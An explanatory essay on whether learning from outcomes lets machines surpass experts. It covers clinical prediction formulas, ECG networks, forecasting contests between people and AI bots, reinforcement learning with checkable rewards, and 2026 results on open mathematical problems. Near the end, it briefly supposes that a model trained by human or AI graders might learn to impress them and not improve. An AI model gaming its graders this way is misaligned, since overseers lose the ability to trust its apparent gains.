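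Goldberg also checked how many ratings a formula needed. Formulas fitted to a psychologist's ratings of 86 patients beat the psychologist on the other 775 in 72 per cent of cases. Their average advantage was 0.02, compared with 0.03 for formulas fitted to all 861. So fewer than a hundred patients were enough for a formula to gain most of the advantage it could get from imitating a psychologist. Greater sample efficiency would have reduced the number of ratings needed without raising the limit on the formula's accuracy.

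One weakness of the study is that the "true" diagnoses were also clinicians' opinions, though those clinicians had presumably examined the patients. The study therefore compares psychologists' guesses from a questionnaire with better-informed judgements, which are usually the closest thing to an outcome available in psychiatry.

### How much the true answers add

Many researchers repeated this kind of study. Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled results from 249 tasks, which ranged from judging patients to predicting invented quantities in a laboratory. Their earlier working paper covers 259 tasks and gives the accuracy of people, of formulas that copy them and of formulas fitted to the true answers. These are average correlations:

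| Judges | People | Formulas that copy them | Formulas fitted to the true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's 29 psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| All judges in the 259 tasks | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Experts only (27 tasks) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Learning from the true answers helped both novices and experts, but copying their judgments helped novices a good deal and experts hardly at all. Experts were already somewhat more consistent than novices, after adjusting for differences between the tasks, and they used more knowledge that a weighted sum can't capture.

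The figures in the last column are somewhat too high, because researchers generally fitted these formulas to the same cases they scored them on. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three pieces of information to combine. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, kept only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave people no feedback. In 52 such tasks, the copies beat the people by an average of 0.07 (0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts). The figure for experts is small enough to be due to chance, and in medicine it was about zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the tasks for measurement error, the overall advantage grew to 0.23, so the size of the effect depends a lot on the method.

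There is broader evidence that formulas fitted to outcomes do well against people. Kaufmann and Wittmann cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies in medicine and psychology, in which statistical prediction was typically at least as accurate as human prediction. People did as well or better in some of the studies.

In Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, telling people the right answer after each case did not measurably improve their learning, at least over the hundred or so cases that a typical experiment lasted. Telling them how each piece of information related to the answer did help. One outcome in a noisy task gives little evidence of which clue deserved more weight, and few people can keep in their heads the running totals needed to work it out. Fitting a formula does that calculation. The Go professionals had a similar problem learning from wins and losses, and they too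 improved once something else had worked out which moves mattered.

### Heart disease that doctors can't see in a tracing

Training a neural network on outcomes may also uncover clues that no specialist knew about, because the network can start from the raw image or signal, while a weighted sum can use only measurements that somebody thought to take.

The electrocardiogram (ECG) is a good test case for this. It records the heart's electrical activity, costs little, and is routine in most hospitals, but it doesn't show the heart's shape or how its valves move. Doctors need an echocardiogram for that, an ultrasound scan that is more expensive and harder to get. Cardiologists can pick up some hints of structural disease from an ECG, but the hints are unreliable.

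EchoNext, a neural network developed by Poterucha and colleagues, learned to predict the result of an echocardiogram from an ECG. According to *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (2026), it was trained on more than a million ECGs paired with echocardiograms, from over 230,000 patients at eight New York hospitals. Given a random patient with structural heart disease and another without, EchoNext scores the patient with the disease higher about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

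Poterucha and colleagues also had 13 cardiologists judge from ECGs whether patients had structural heart disease. The cardiologists were right 64 per cent of the time and EchoNext 77 per cent. A network trained on these cardiologists' readings would have learned from labels that were wrong in more than a third of cases. It could have averaged out some of those errors, but not the ones made because no cardiologist recognises the relevant pattern. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a 2025 review, attributes the success of networks like EchoNext to subtle patterns across the whole tracing that human readers cannot perceive.

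An earlier network, rECHOmmend, used over two million ECGs together with patients' age and sex. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that when the network's developers applied it to old records, it flagged 11 per cent of the patients with no known structural disease, and 41 per cent of those it flagged had the disease on an echocardiogram within a year. When the developers set it to catch 90 per cent of cases, a little under half of the patients it flagged had the disease. This makes it useful for deciding who should have a scan, but it is far from accurate enough to replace the scan.

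Networks find unexpected information in the ultrasound images too. Ghorbani, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation of echocardiograms*, trained a network to recognise things a cardiologist can see, such as pacemaker leads. The same approach also predicted patient characteristics that affect the risk of heart disease and that people can't readily see in the images.

These comparisons use stored data, and a tool that does well on them can still make no difference in a clinic. At least one randomised trial suggests that ECG tools do make a difference. Yao and colleagues (2021) tested an ECG network that had learned from echocardiograms to detect a weakly pumping heart. They assigned 120 primary care teams, with 22,641 patients, to receive the network's results or continue as usual. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1 per cent of patients in the first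 group and 1.6 per cent in the second. The network helped doctors find cases they would otherwise have missed or found later. The trial did not establish whether those patients lived longer.

### Labels from specialists and labels from patients

Training on specialists' opinions can still produce an excellent system. In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues at Google trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye. They used about 128,000 photographs, each graded several times by members of a panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. On new photographs, the network's diagnoses very closely matched the majority verdict of a group of ophthalmologists.

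A network like this can be more reliable than one tired doctor, as Goldberg's formulas were. But the test treats the majority verdict as the truth, so if the network detected early damage that the whole group had missed, that would count as a mistake. Finding out who was right would require an outcome such as later loss of sight.

Pierson and colleagues did something similar for knees in 2021. Radiologists grade arthritis in X-rays on a standard scale, but the grades often don't match how much pain a patient is in. The mismatch is larger for Black patients, who report more pain than white patients whose X-rays get the same grade. One explanation was that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

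Pierson and colleagues used X-rays from a study of 4,172 people to train a network to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the radiologists' grades. The standard grades accounted for 9 per cent of the difference in pain between Black and white patients, while the network's scores accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that were missing from the radiologists' scale, and a network trained to reproduce the grades would have learned to leave them out too.

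Reported pain is an unusual outcome because it depends partly on temperament and circumstances. Doctors use the severity of arthritis to help decide who gets a new knee, but Pierson and colleagues did not test whether patients chosen by the network's score would do better after surgery.

### When the outcomes mislead

EchoNext was trained only on people who had had an echocardiogram. *Transportability* notes that access, cost and referral habits all affect who gets one. People whose doctors saw no reason for a scan, or who couldn't afford one, have no labels in the training data. The network may therefore be less accurate for the people screening is most meant to reach, and the errors are hard to detect without labels for them. The 41 per cent figure for rECHOmmend has a related problem, because patients who never had a scan could not count as cases.

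Treatment distorts outcomes in another way. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a system that learned from hospital records which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One rule it learned was that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia dangerous and sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent these patients home, more of them would have died.

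More records of the same kind would only make a learner surer of the mistake, as happened with the doctor who spread typhoid while diagnosing it. To correct the mistake, the learner needs to see what happens without the treatment, in a randomised trial or in places where doctors treat patients differently. Where withholding the treatment would be unethical, the expert's knowledge of why the pattern exists may be the only protection.

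Most of these tests also cover only a small part of a doctor's work, so beating specialists on one is an achievement but doesn't make a system a better doctor. *Differential diagnosis of common etiologies of left ventricular hypertrophy* (2022) reports a comparison between a neural network and two specialists at identifying the cause of a thickened heart muscle from ultrasound. The network was right in 92.3 per cent of cases and the specialists in 80 and 80.6 per cent. The specialists had done considerably worse with one view of the heart than with five combined. They might have closed more of the gap with the patient's history and blood tests, which they would normally have in a clinic.

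### Experts and superforecasters

Experts have done badly at predicting world events, even though these seem easier to learn from because everyone eventually sees what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

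Commentators rarely have to give a probability, and hardly anyone scores their predictions afterwards. Tetlock and his colleagues later ran a team in a forecasting tournament where every forecast was scored. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the tournament from 2011. About 2 per cent of the participants stayed well ahead of the rest from year to year. Tetlock's team called them superforecasters, and they have been the human standard for AI forecasters ever since.

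The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well people and AI systems predict future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public, and would match superforecasters in late 2026 if the trend continued.

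By July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the results of several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms.

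This result is less certain because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the different questions that AI systems have faced since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this limitation. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

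The other objection is that on questions from prediction platforms, forecasters see the platform's current price, which already sums up what many people think. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored worse than the price they had been given, and that none demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than knowing when to submit the price unchanged.

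### Professionals against bots

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid both problems, because people and bots (forecasting programs built on language models) answer the same new questions in the same season, and the bots have no access to the professionals' forecasts. According to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots competed in the spring of 2026, with each group combining its predictions on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

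A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. These are the bot team's scores per question in all the seasons with a comparison:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
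| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from luck. In the spring, the professionals forecast better on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the bots did better, their margins were larger.

Individual professionals are still ahead of individual bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

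Combining bots helped only up to a point. In the summer, the ten best combined came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while all 274 combined trailed by 12.08. Many of the weaker bots presumably make the same errors, so including them in the average adds those errors instead of cancelling them.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a different Metaculus contest, open to everyone, a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

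AI forecasters have thus gone from clearly worse than the best people to about equal in roughly a year. It is harder to say than in chess whether they will keep improving, because nobody knows how predictable world events are.

### Training on questions that have resolved

The leading bots combine several methods, so their rankings don't show how much each method contributes. Cassi's system searches for news, breaks questions into smaller ones and pools the forecasts of several models. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a similar mixture and adds a statistical correction for the models' habitual biases. The paper reports that the system matched the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench. However, the answers to the test questions were already known, and *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that a system with a search engine can come across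 the answer in such a test. The system was also tested on 64 questions about events that hadn't happened yet, but these were too few to show a difference in accuracy between the system and the market.

Other researchers train the model itself on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes the steps for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters:

1. The model receives information from before an event and reasons its way to a probability, four separate times.
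2. Once the outcome is known, each attempt earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
3. The program subtracts the average of the four scores from each one.
4. Training makes the reasoning behind above-average attempts more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose the four attempts put the chance of an event at 50, 60, 70 and 90 per cent, and the event happens. Their scores are −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.11, which average −0.42. Training then favours the reasoning that led to 70 and especially 90 per cent.

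That may be the wrong lesson. If the true chance was 70 per cent, the attempt that forecast 90 was overconfident and got lucky. Over many such events the scoring corrects this, because a forecast of 90 per cent scores very badly when the event fails to happen. It would average −0.76, against −0.61 for a forecast of 70. But the difference doesn't show up in a single event, so the model needs a large number of them, and a developer can't speed up elections the way DeepMind could speed up games of Go. Human sample efficiency would therefore help most here.

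*FutureWorld* (2026) deals with the delay by storing a model's predictions about live events and updating the model when the results come in. In its experiments, predictions improved over time. Most groups instead use past questions and try to hide everything published afterwards from the model.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model in this way on about 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model had to search the web for its own evidence, so the reward also shaped how it did its research. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The two were about equally accurate, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run. Training on a couple of thousand outcomes can apparently make up for a large difference in general ability.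 Afifi and colleagues compared their model with other models, so the result doesn't show that outcome training takes a model past the best human forecasters.

Some forecasts never have an outcome to learn from. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, believes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, and asks how far this success extends to other kinds. One of his examples is how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what the market would have done under the other. Government ministers and company directors face such questions whenever they choose between two policies, and a model trained only on resolved questions has had no feedback on its answers to them.

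## Language models trained on answers that can be checked

Checkable tasks are those whose answers can be marked right or wrong easily and reliably, often by a program. A program can mark a sum or test a piece of code in under a second, while a forecaster may wait a year for an outcome. Checkable tasks therefore give language models more outcome feedback than hospitals or elections could supply, and developers now use them heavily in training.

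### How the training works

Pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly of human text, produces a base model, which imitates that text. The next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, typically works like the forecasting model's training on resolved questions. The model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. But here a program can mark each final answer immediately, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

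Nobody has to write a model solution, so the model can learn a method that no teacher showed it.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. Subtracting the average mark of 0.25 gives each right solution +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, the average is 0 and every solution gets 0, so training changes nothing, even if one solution had only a single mistake.

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^8. This is 57 per cent when p is 10 per cent, but when p is one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight contains a success. As in StarCraft, greater sample efficiency would not make that first success come sooner.

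*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that training is least informative where it is most needed, because the problems just beyond a model's ability call for new ways of reasoning but produce no successful attempts to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get the model past this obstacle.

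### Does it add ability or reliability?

If training can reinforce only what a model already does occasionally, it might add no new abilities. Researchers test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. They usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

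On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model might solve each problem 10 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve 60 of them 90 per cent of the time and never solve the other 40.

| | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 99.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve given many attempts.

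Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. For their mathematics tests, they compared base models with versions given reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, so that any difference came from the rewards. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable, which researchers call sharpening, and made the models' attempts less varied.

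A small experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning raised the model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and its scores at 4 to 16 attempts by about 4.8 points, but the base model scored higher at 64 attempts. The paper calls this result decisive, which is too strong because the test had only 30 problems, so a single problem was worth 3.3 points.

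### Objections to the sharpening view

One objection is that pass@k rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that developers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, trained models did better than base models at every number of attempts. The base models' lead at large k may have come partly from right answers reached through bad reasoning. However, the stricter measure depends on judging the reasoning accurately, which is harder than comparing two numbers.

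The choice of task also seems to matter. The best-known argument for this is ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues on longer runs of reinforcement learning. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), they hold that the crossover appears only in specialised domains that the base model had already learned well, and that reinforcement learning can add a great deal elsewhere. *The Invisible Leash*'s own conclusion is that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve. It also questions whether rewards alone could produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2 (2019).

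*KARL* (2026) provides some support from outside mathematics for Liu and colleagues' findings. The paper describes training agents, which are models that act over many steps, on tasks that require finding and using information. After training, the best score among k attempts was higher for every k, and the agents solved some tasks that they had never solved before.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reported results that either side could use. They followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, through 13 stages of training on school word problems. Its success rate rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent on the first attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent with 256 attempts. They call this sharpening, because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. But the share of problems it failed to solve in 256 attempts fell from 5.5 to 3.1 per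 cent, whereas pure sharpening would have left that share unchanged or raised it.

They also planted mistakes in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every stage of training, so the model had apparently not become better at representing mistakes. However, the model and its gain in accuracy were both small, and longer training might change more.

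### When more reliable steps add up to a new ability

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills that a model then combines. For example, suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it completes the proof 36 per cent of the time.

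The model has only become more reliable at each step, yet it has gone from almost never finding the proof to finding it in about three attempts. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. With unlimited attempts, a base model that gives every token some small probability would eventually write any proof by chance. But 256 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, and for most practical purposes the difference wouldn't matter to a mathematician.

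*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but only as part of a larger system in which search, interaction with the world or new information changes what the model tries. On this view, changing how often the model makes attempts it already makes is not enough. AlphaGo Zero fits this description well because its search found better moves than its network proposed, and training then taught the network to propose them.

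Even sharpening alone could take a model past human experts. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in 70 per cent of its attempts at a problem and finds the right answer in 5 per cent. The best an imitator could do is choose the most common answer, which is always the mistake. A checker can identify the correct attempts, and training can then make the right answer the most common one. Shared errors therefore do not limit a model trained with a checker in the way they limit a vote, provided that the model sometimes avoids them.

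### Problems that no expert had solved

Yue and colleagues compared models with earlier versions of the same models. Problems that the best people had tried and failed to solve are a better test of whether models surpass them. In 2026, language models solved many such problems in mathematics.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. It concerns the largest number of pairs, among n points on a plane, that can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that gives

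n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. As OpenAI (2026) reports, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid relies on the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used theorems from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable ones exist. Specialists already knew these theorems, but it was a great surprise that the theorems applied to distances on a plane.

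The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

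The counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, maps three numbers to three numbers and has a determinant of −2 everywhere. But it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand in a few minutes.

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant of a map like this could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel. That gives several times more conditions than coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the map. Mathematicians later worked out a geometric explanation based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product generally has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three inputs can lead to the same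 output.

On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate about 9 per cent. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each result took roughly three hours of the computing power behind an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

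In December, another unnamed internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, accepted the proof that at least one such space exists.

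*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people with heavy help from it, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models.

Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, for which a program can often generate and test candidates. Most of the others were general proofs, which are much harder to find by trial and error. The release therefore does not support the idea that AI does well mainly on problems that a single counterexample can settle.

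### What the developers have disclosed

Judging whether outcome feedback made these results possible requires knowing how the developers trained the models and what help the models had while they worked. Public information about this is patchy.

OpenAI describes the model that solved the unit distance problem as a general-purpose reasoning model, a term that usually means a language model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before it answers. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics or build it into a system for searching through proof strategies. It does not say in the announcement which tasks or rewards it used in training. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof, and OpenAI says that a group of outside mathematicians also checked it.

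OpenAI's researchers told Scientific American a little more about an earlier model, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They said they had rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning and then let the model think for hours instead of minutes. One of them said the extra thinking time brought surprising gains. The researchers did not explain how they decided which behaviour was good.

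Computer checking seems to have come late in at least some of the work. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's account of ten results from August, in which the model found the arguments first and formalised them afterwards. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most results in the October release came from giving a single prompt to a single agent. It is unclear from this description whether the agent could run programs, or Lean itself, as it worked. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

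The lead paper on the Poincaré conjecture uses a tool called Khovanov homology to distinguish the new spaces from the ordinary sphere. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions to a set of equations from physics. Lean has therefore confirmed the result without checking the paper's main argument.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. We can't tell from that credit how Anthropic trained the model or how many candidate maps the model tried. Computer algebra software can test a candidate in moments, so a model with access to it could have had excellent feedback during the search.

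Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a collection of problems with no known solution, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI sells access to the programs, and OpenAI is so far the only buyer. A developer could use them to train a model, to let the model check its own work, or only to test it after training.

### Feedback or breadth

The 2026 results have two plausible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning made the models better at mathematics than the people whose writing they learned from. The other is that the models knew more mathematics than any person and could keep trying for longer, so they found combinations of existing ideas that people had missed.

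There is good evidence that breadth and persistence mattered. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that AI can try all known methods and pursue them for longer than people can without being overwhelmed.

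Later results also drew on existing work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Kim Morrison's *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) explains that one of the two Poincaré proofs follows a research programme Morrison helped to develop. The models may have succeeded here because they had read papers in both of the fields that a problem connected, which few people had done.

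But mathematicians also build on each other's techniques, so borrowed methods don't show that a model lacks ability of its own. In some cases the model departed from the approach on which people had got stuck. One problem in the October release was whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues say it had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions in the required way. The model's proof doesn't need that definition.

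Besides knowledge and persistence, a model needs the ability to tell a promising idea from a bad one. An agent working alone for three hours has to notice its own errors and abandon arguments that aren't working. Text contains relatively few examples of this, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and rarely their failed attempts. Reinforcement learning trains this ability directly by rewarding correct answers, since a model that catches its mistakes is more likely to reach one. It therefore probably contributed a good deal, but this is an inference from how the training works, not a measured effect.

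The two explanations would be easier to separate with experiments that only the developers can run:

- They could give the base model the same problems, the same amount of computing and the same final check as the trained model. If it solved a similar number, human knowledge and search would be enough. OpenAI measured how often its models solve the unit distance problem with different amounts of thinking, and could do the same for a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning.
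- They could remove a field from the training text. A model that had never read any algebraic number theory but still disproved Erdős's conjecture would have had to invent the tools itself.
- They could train one base model for different lengths of time on checkable tasks that share no techniques with the open problems. If longer training led to more solutions, the feedback must have improved its reasoning in general.

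Until someone publishes such a comparison, the most reasonable view is that both explanations are partly right. The models learned most of their mathematics from people, and reinforcement learning probably enabled them to use it in arguments too long for a base model to complete. If so, mathematicians had been held back partly by how much one person can read and how long they can concentrate. In this respect mathematics differs from psychotherapy, where more experience of the same kind seems to have helped very little.

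The models surpassed mathematicians without learning as efficiently as people do. They trained on far more text than any mathematician has read, and practised on problems that a checker could mark as often as necessary.

### Tasks without a checker

If reinforcement learning teaches general habits, such as trying another approach or looking for mistakes, it should also help with tasks that can't be marked automatically. The gains should stay close to the training tasks if it teaches only how to satisfy a particular checker.

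The 2025 olympiad provided some early evidence of wider gains. It requires full written proofs, which a program cannot grade by comparing them with a known answer. About a month earlier, according to The Decoder, Tao had said that developers could not hire enough people to grade such proofs for training. Prediction markets gave AI less than a 20 per cent chance of winning gold that year, but OpenAI's model did. Alexander Wei, one of its developers, said that it was a general reasoning system that they had not tailored to the competition. Skill learned on tasks with simple answers may have carried over to proofs. But OpenAI could also have used another model to grade proofs during training, in which case less skill needed to carry over.

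Research mathematics is a harder test. In February 2026, an internal OpenAI model attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that specialists drew from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The hundreds of results that followed that year show that models can write correct proofs of this kind.

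A proof is still either right or wrong, even when checking it takes an expert a month. Moving from short answers to proofs is a smaller step than moving to business strategies or novels, where experts can disagree about quality indefinitely. Wei made a similar point in the Scientific American interview, saying that more general AI would face tasks that are more loosely specified and harder to judge.

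Some qualities of mathematical work have no checker either, and here the models' lead is less clear. OpenAI wrote that the outside mathematicians' companion paper on the unit distance problem gives a "substantially richer picture" than the model's solution alone. One of those mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem and answered "a moderated yes". When OpenAI announced the October release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised to improve the citations, explanations and presentation in future papers, none of which a proof checker tests. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI may have put less effort into the writing.

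A better test would train a copy of a base model only on checkable tasks, then have experts compare the two models' work on tasks such as legal advice or research plans, without knowing which model produced which. Both models would have to be given the same amount of computing for each answer, because the copy might otherwise do better just by thinking for longer.

Developers can also train a model on such tasks directly, with experts or a second model grading its attempts. The model could learn to outperform its graders, as a good coach's students outperform the coach. It would stop improving once the graders could no longer tell which of two attempts was better, and it might learn to impress them instead.

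## Which fields machines passed first and how long it took

Programs caught up with the best draughts player in the 1990s, and passed the best chess player in the 2000s and the best Go player in 2017. Language models began only in 2026 to solve problems that had stumped the best mathematicians, and the best people are still ahead in many other kinds of work. The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to go from a beginner's level to that of the best players in several games.

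### Decades of research and days of training

| Game | Beginner's level | Top level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | December 2018 | about 21 |

The end dates are firmer than the start dates. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the end date at 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above the human record of 2882. It did not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, since winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player overall. The start date comes from an unsourced graph in a 1999 book, which rates a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level.

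The other start dates are no better documented. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses about the 1980s, when Go programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings. For draughts, the evidence in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) includes a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw a program play. The end date for draughts is also a little uncertain, because the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994 before he withdrew due to illness.

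In StarCraft, machines had reached only a high professional level. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures the time from the game's release in 1998 to AlphaStar's 5–0 win over a strong professional. It starts at the release because people who write StarCraft programs said privately that a program could have beaten a newcomer from the start. Korzekwa warns that the comparison with human players depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

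All these figures measure how long a whole field of research took, and a single training run can make the same progress far more quickly. AlphaGo Zero took three days to make progress that had taken Go programs as a group more than 30 years. Researchers spent most of those years looking for a method that worked, while computers became fast enough to run it.

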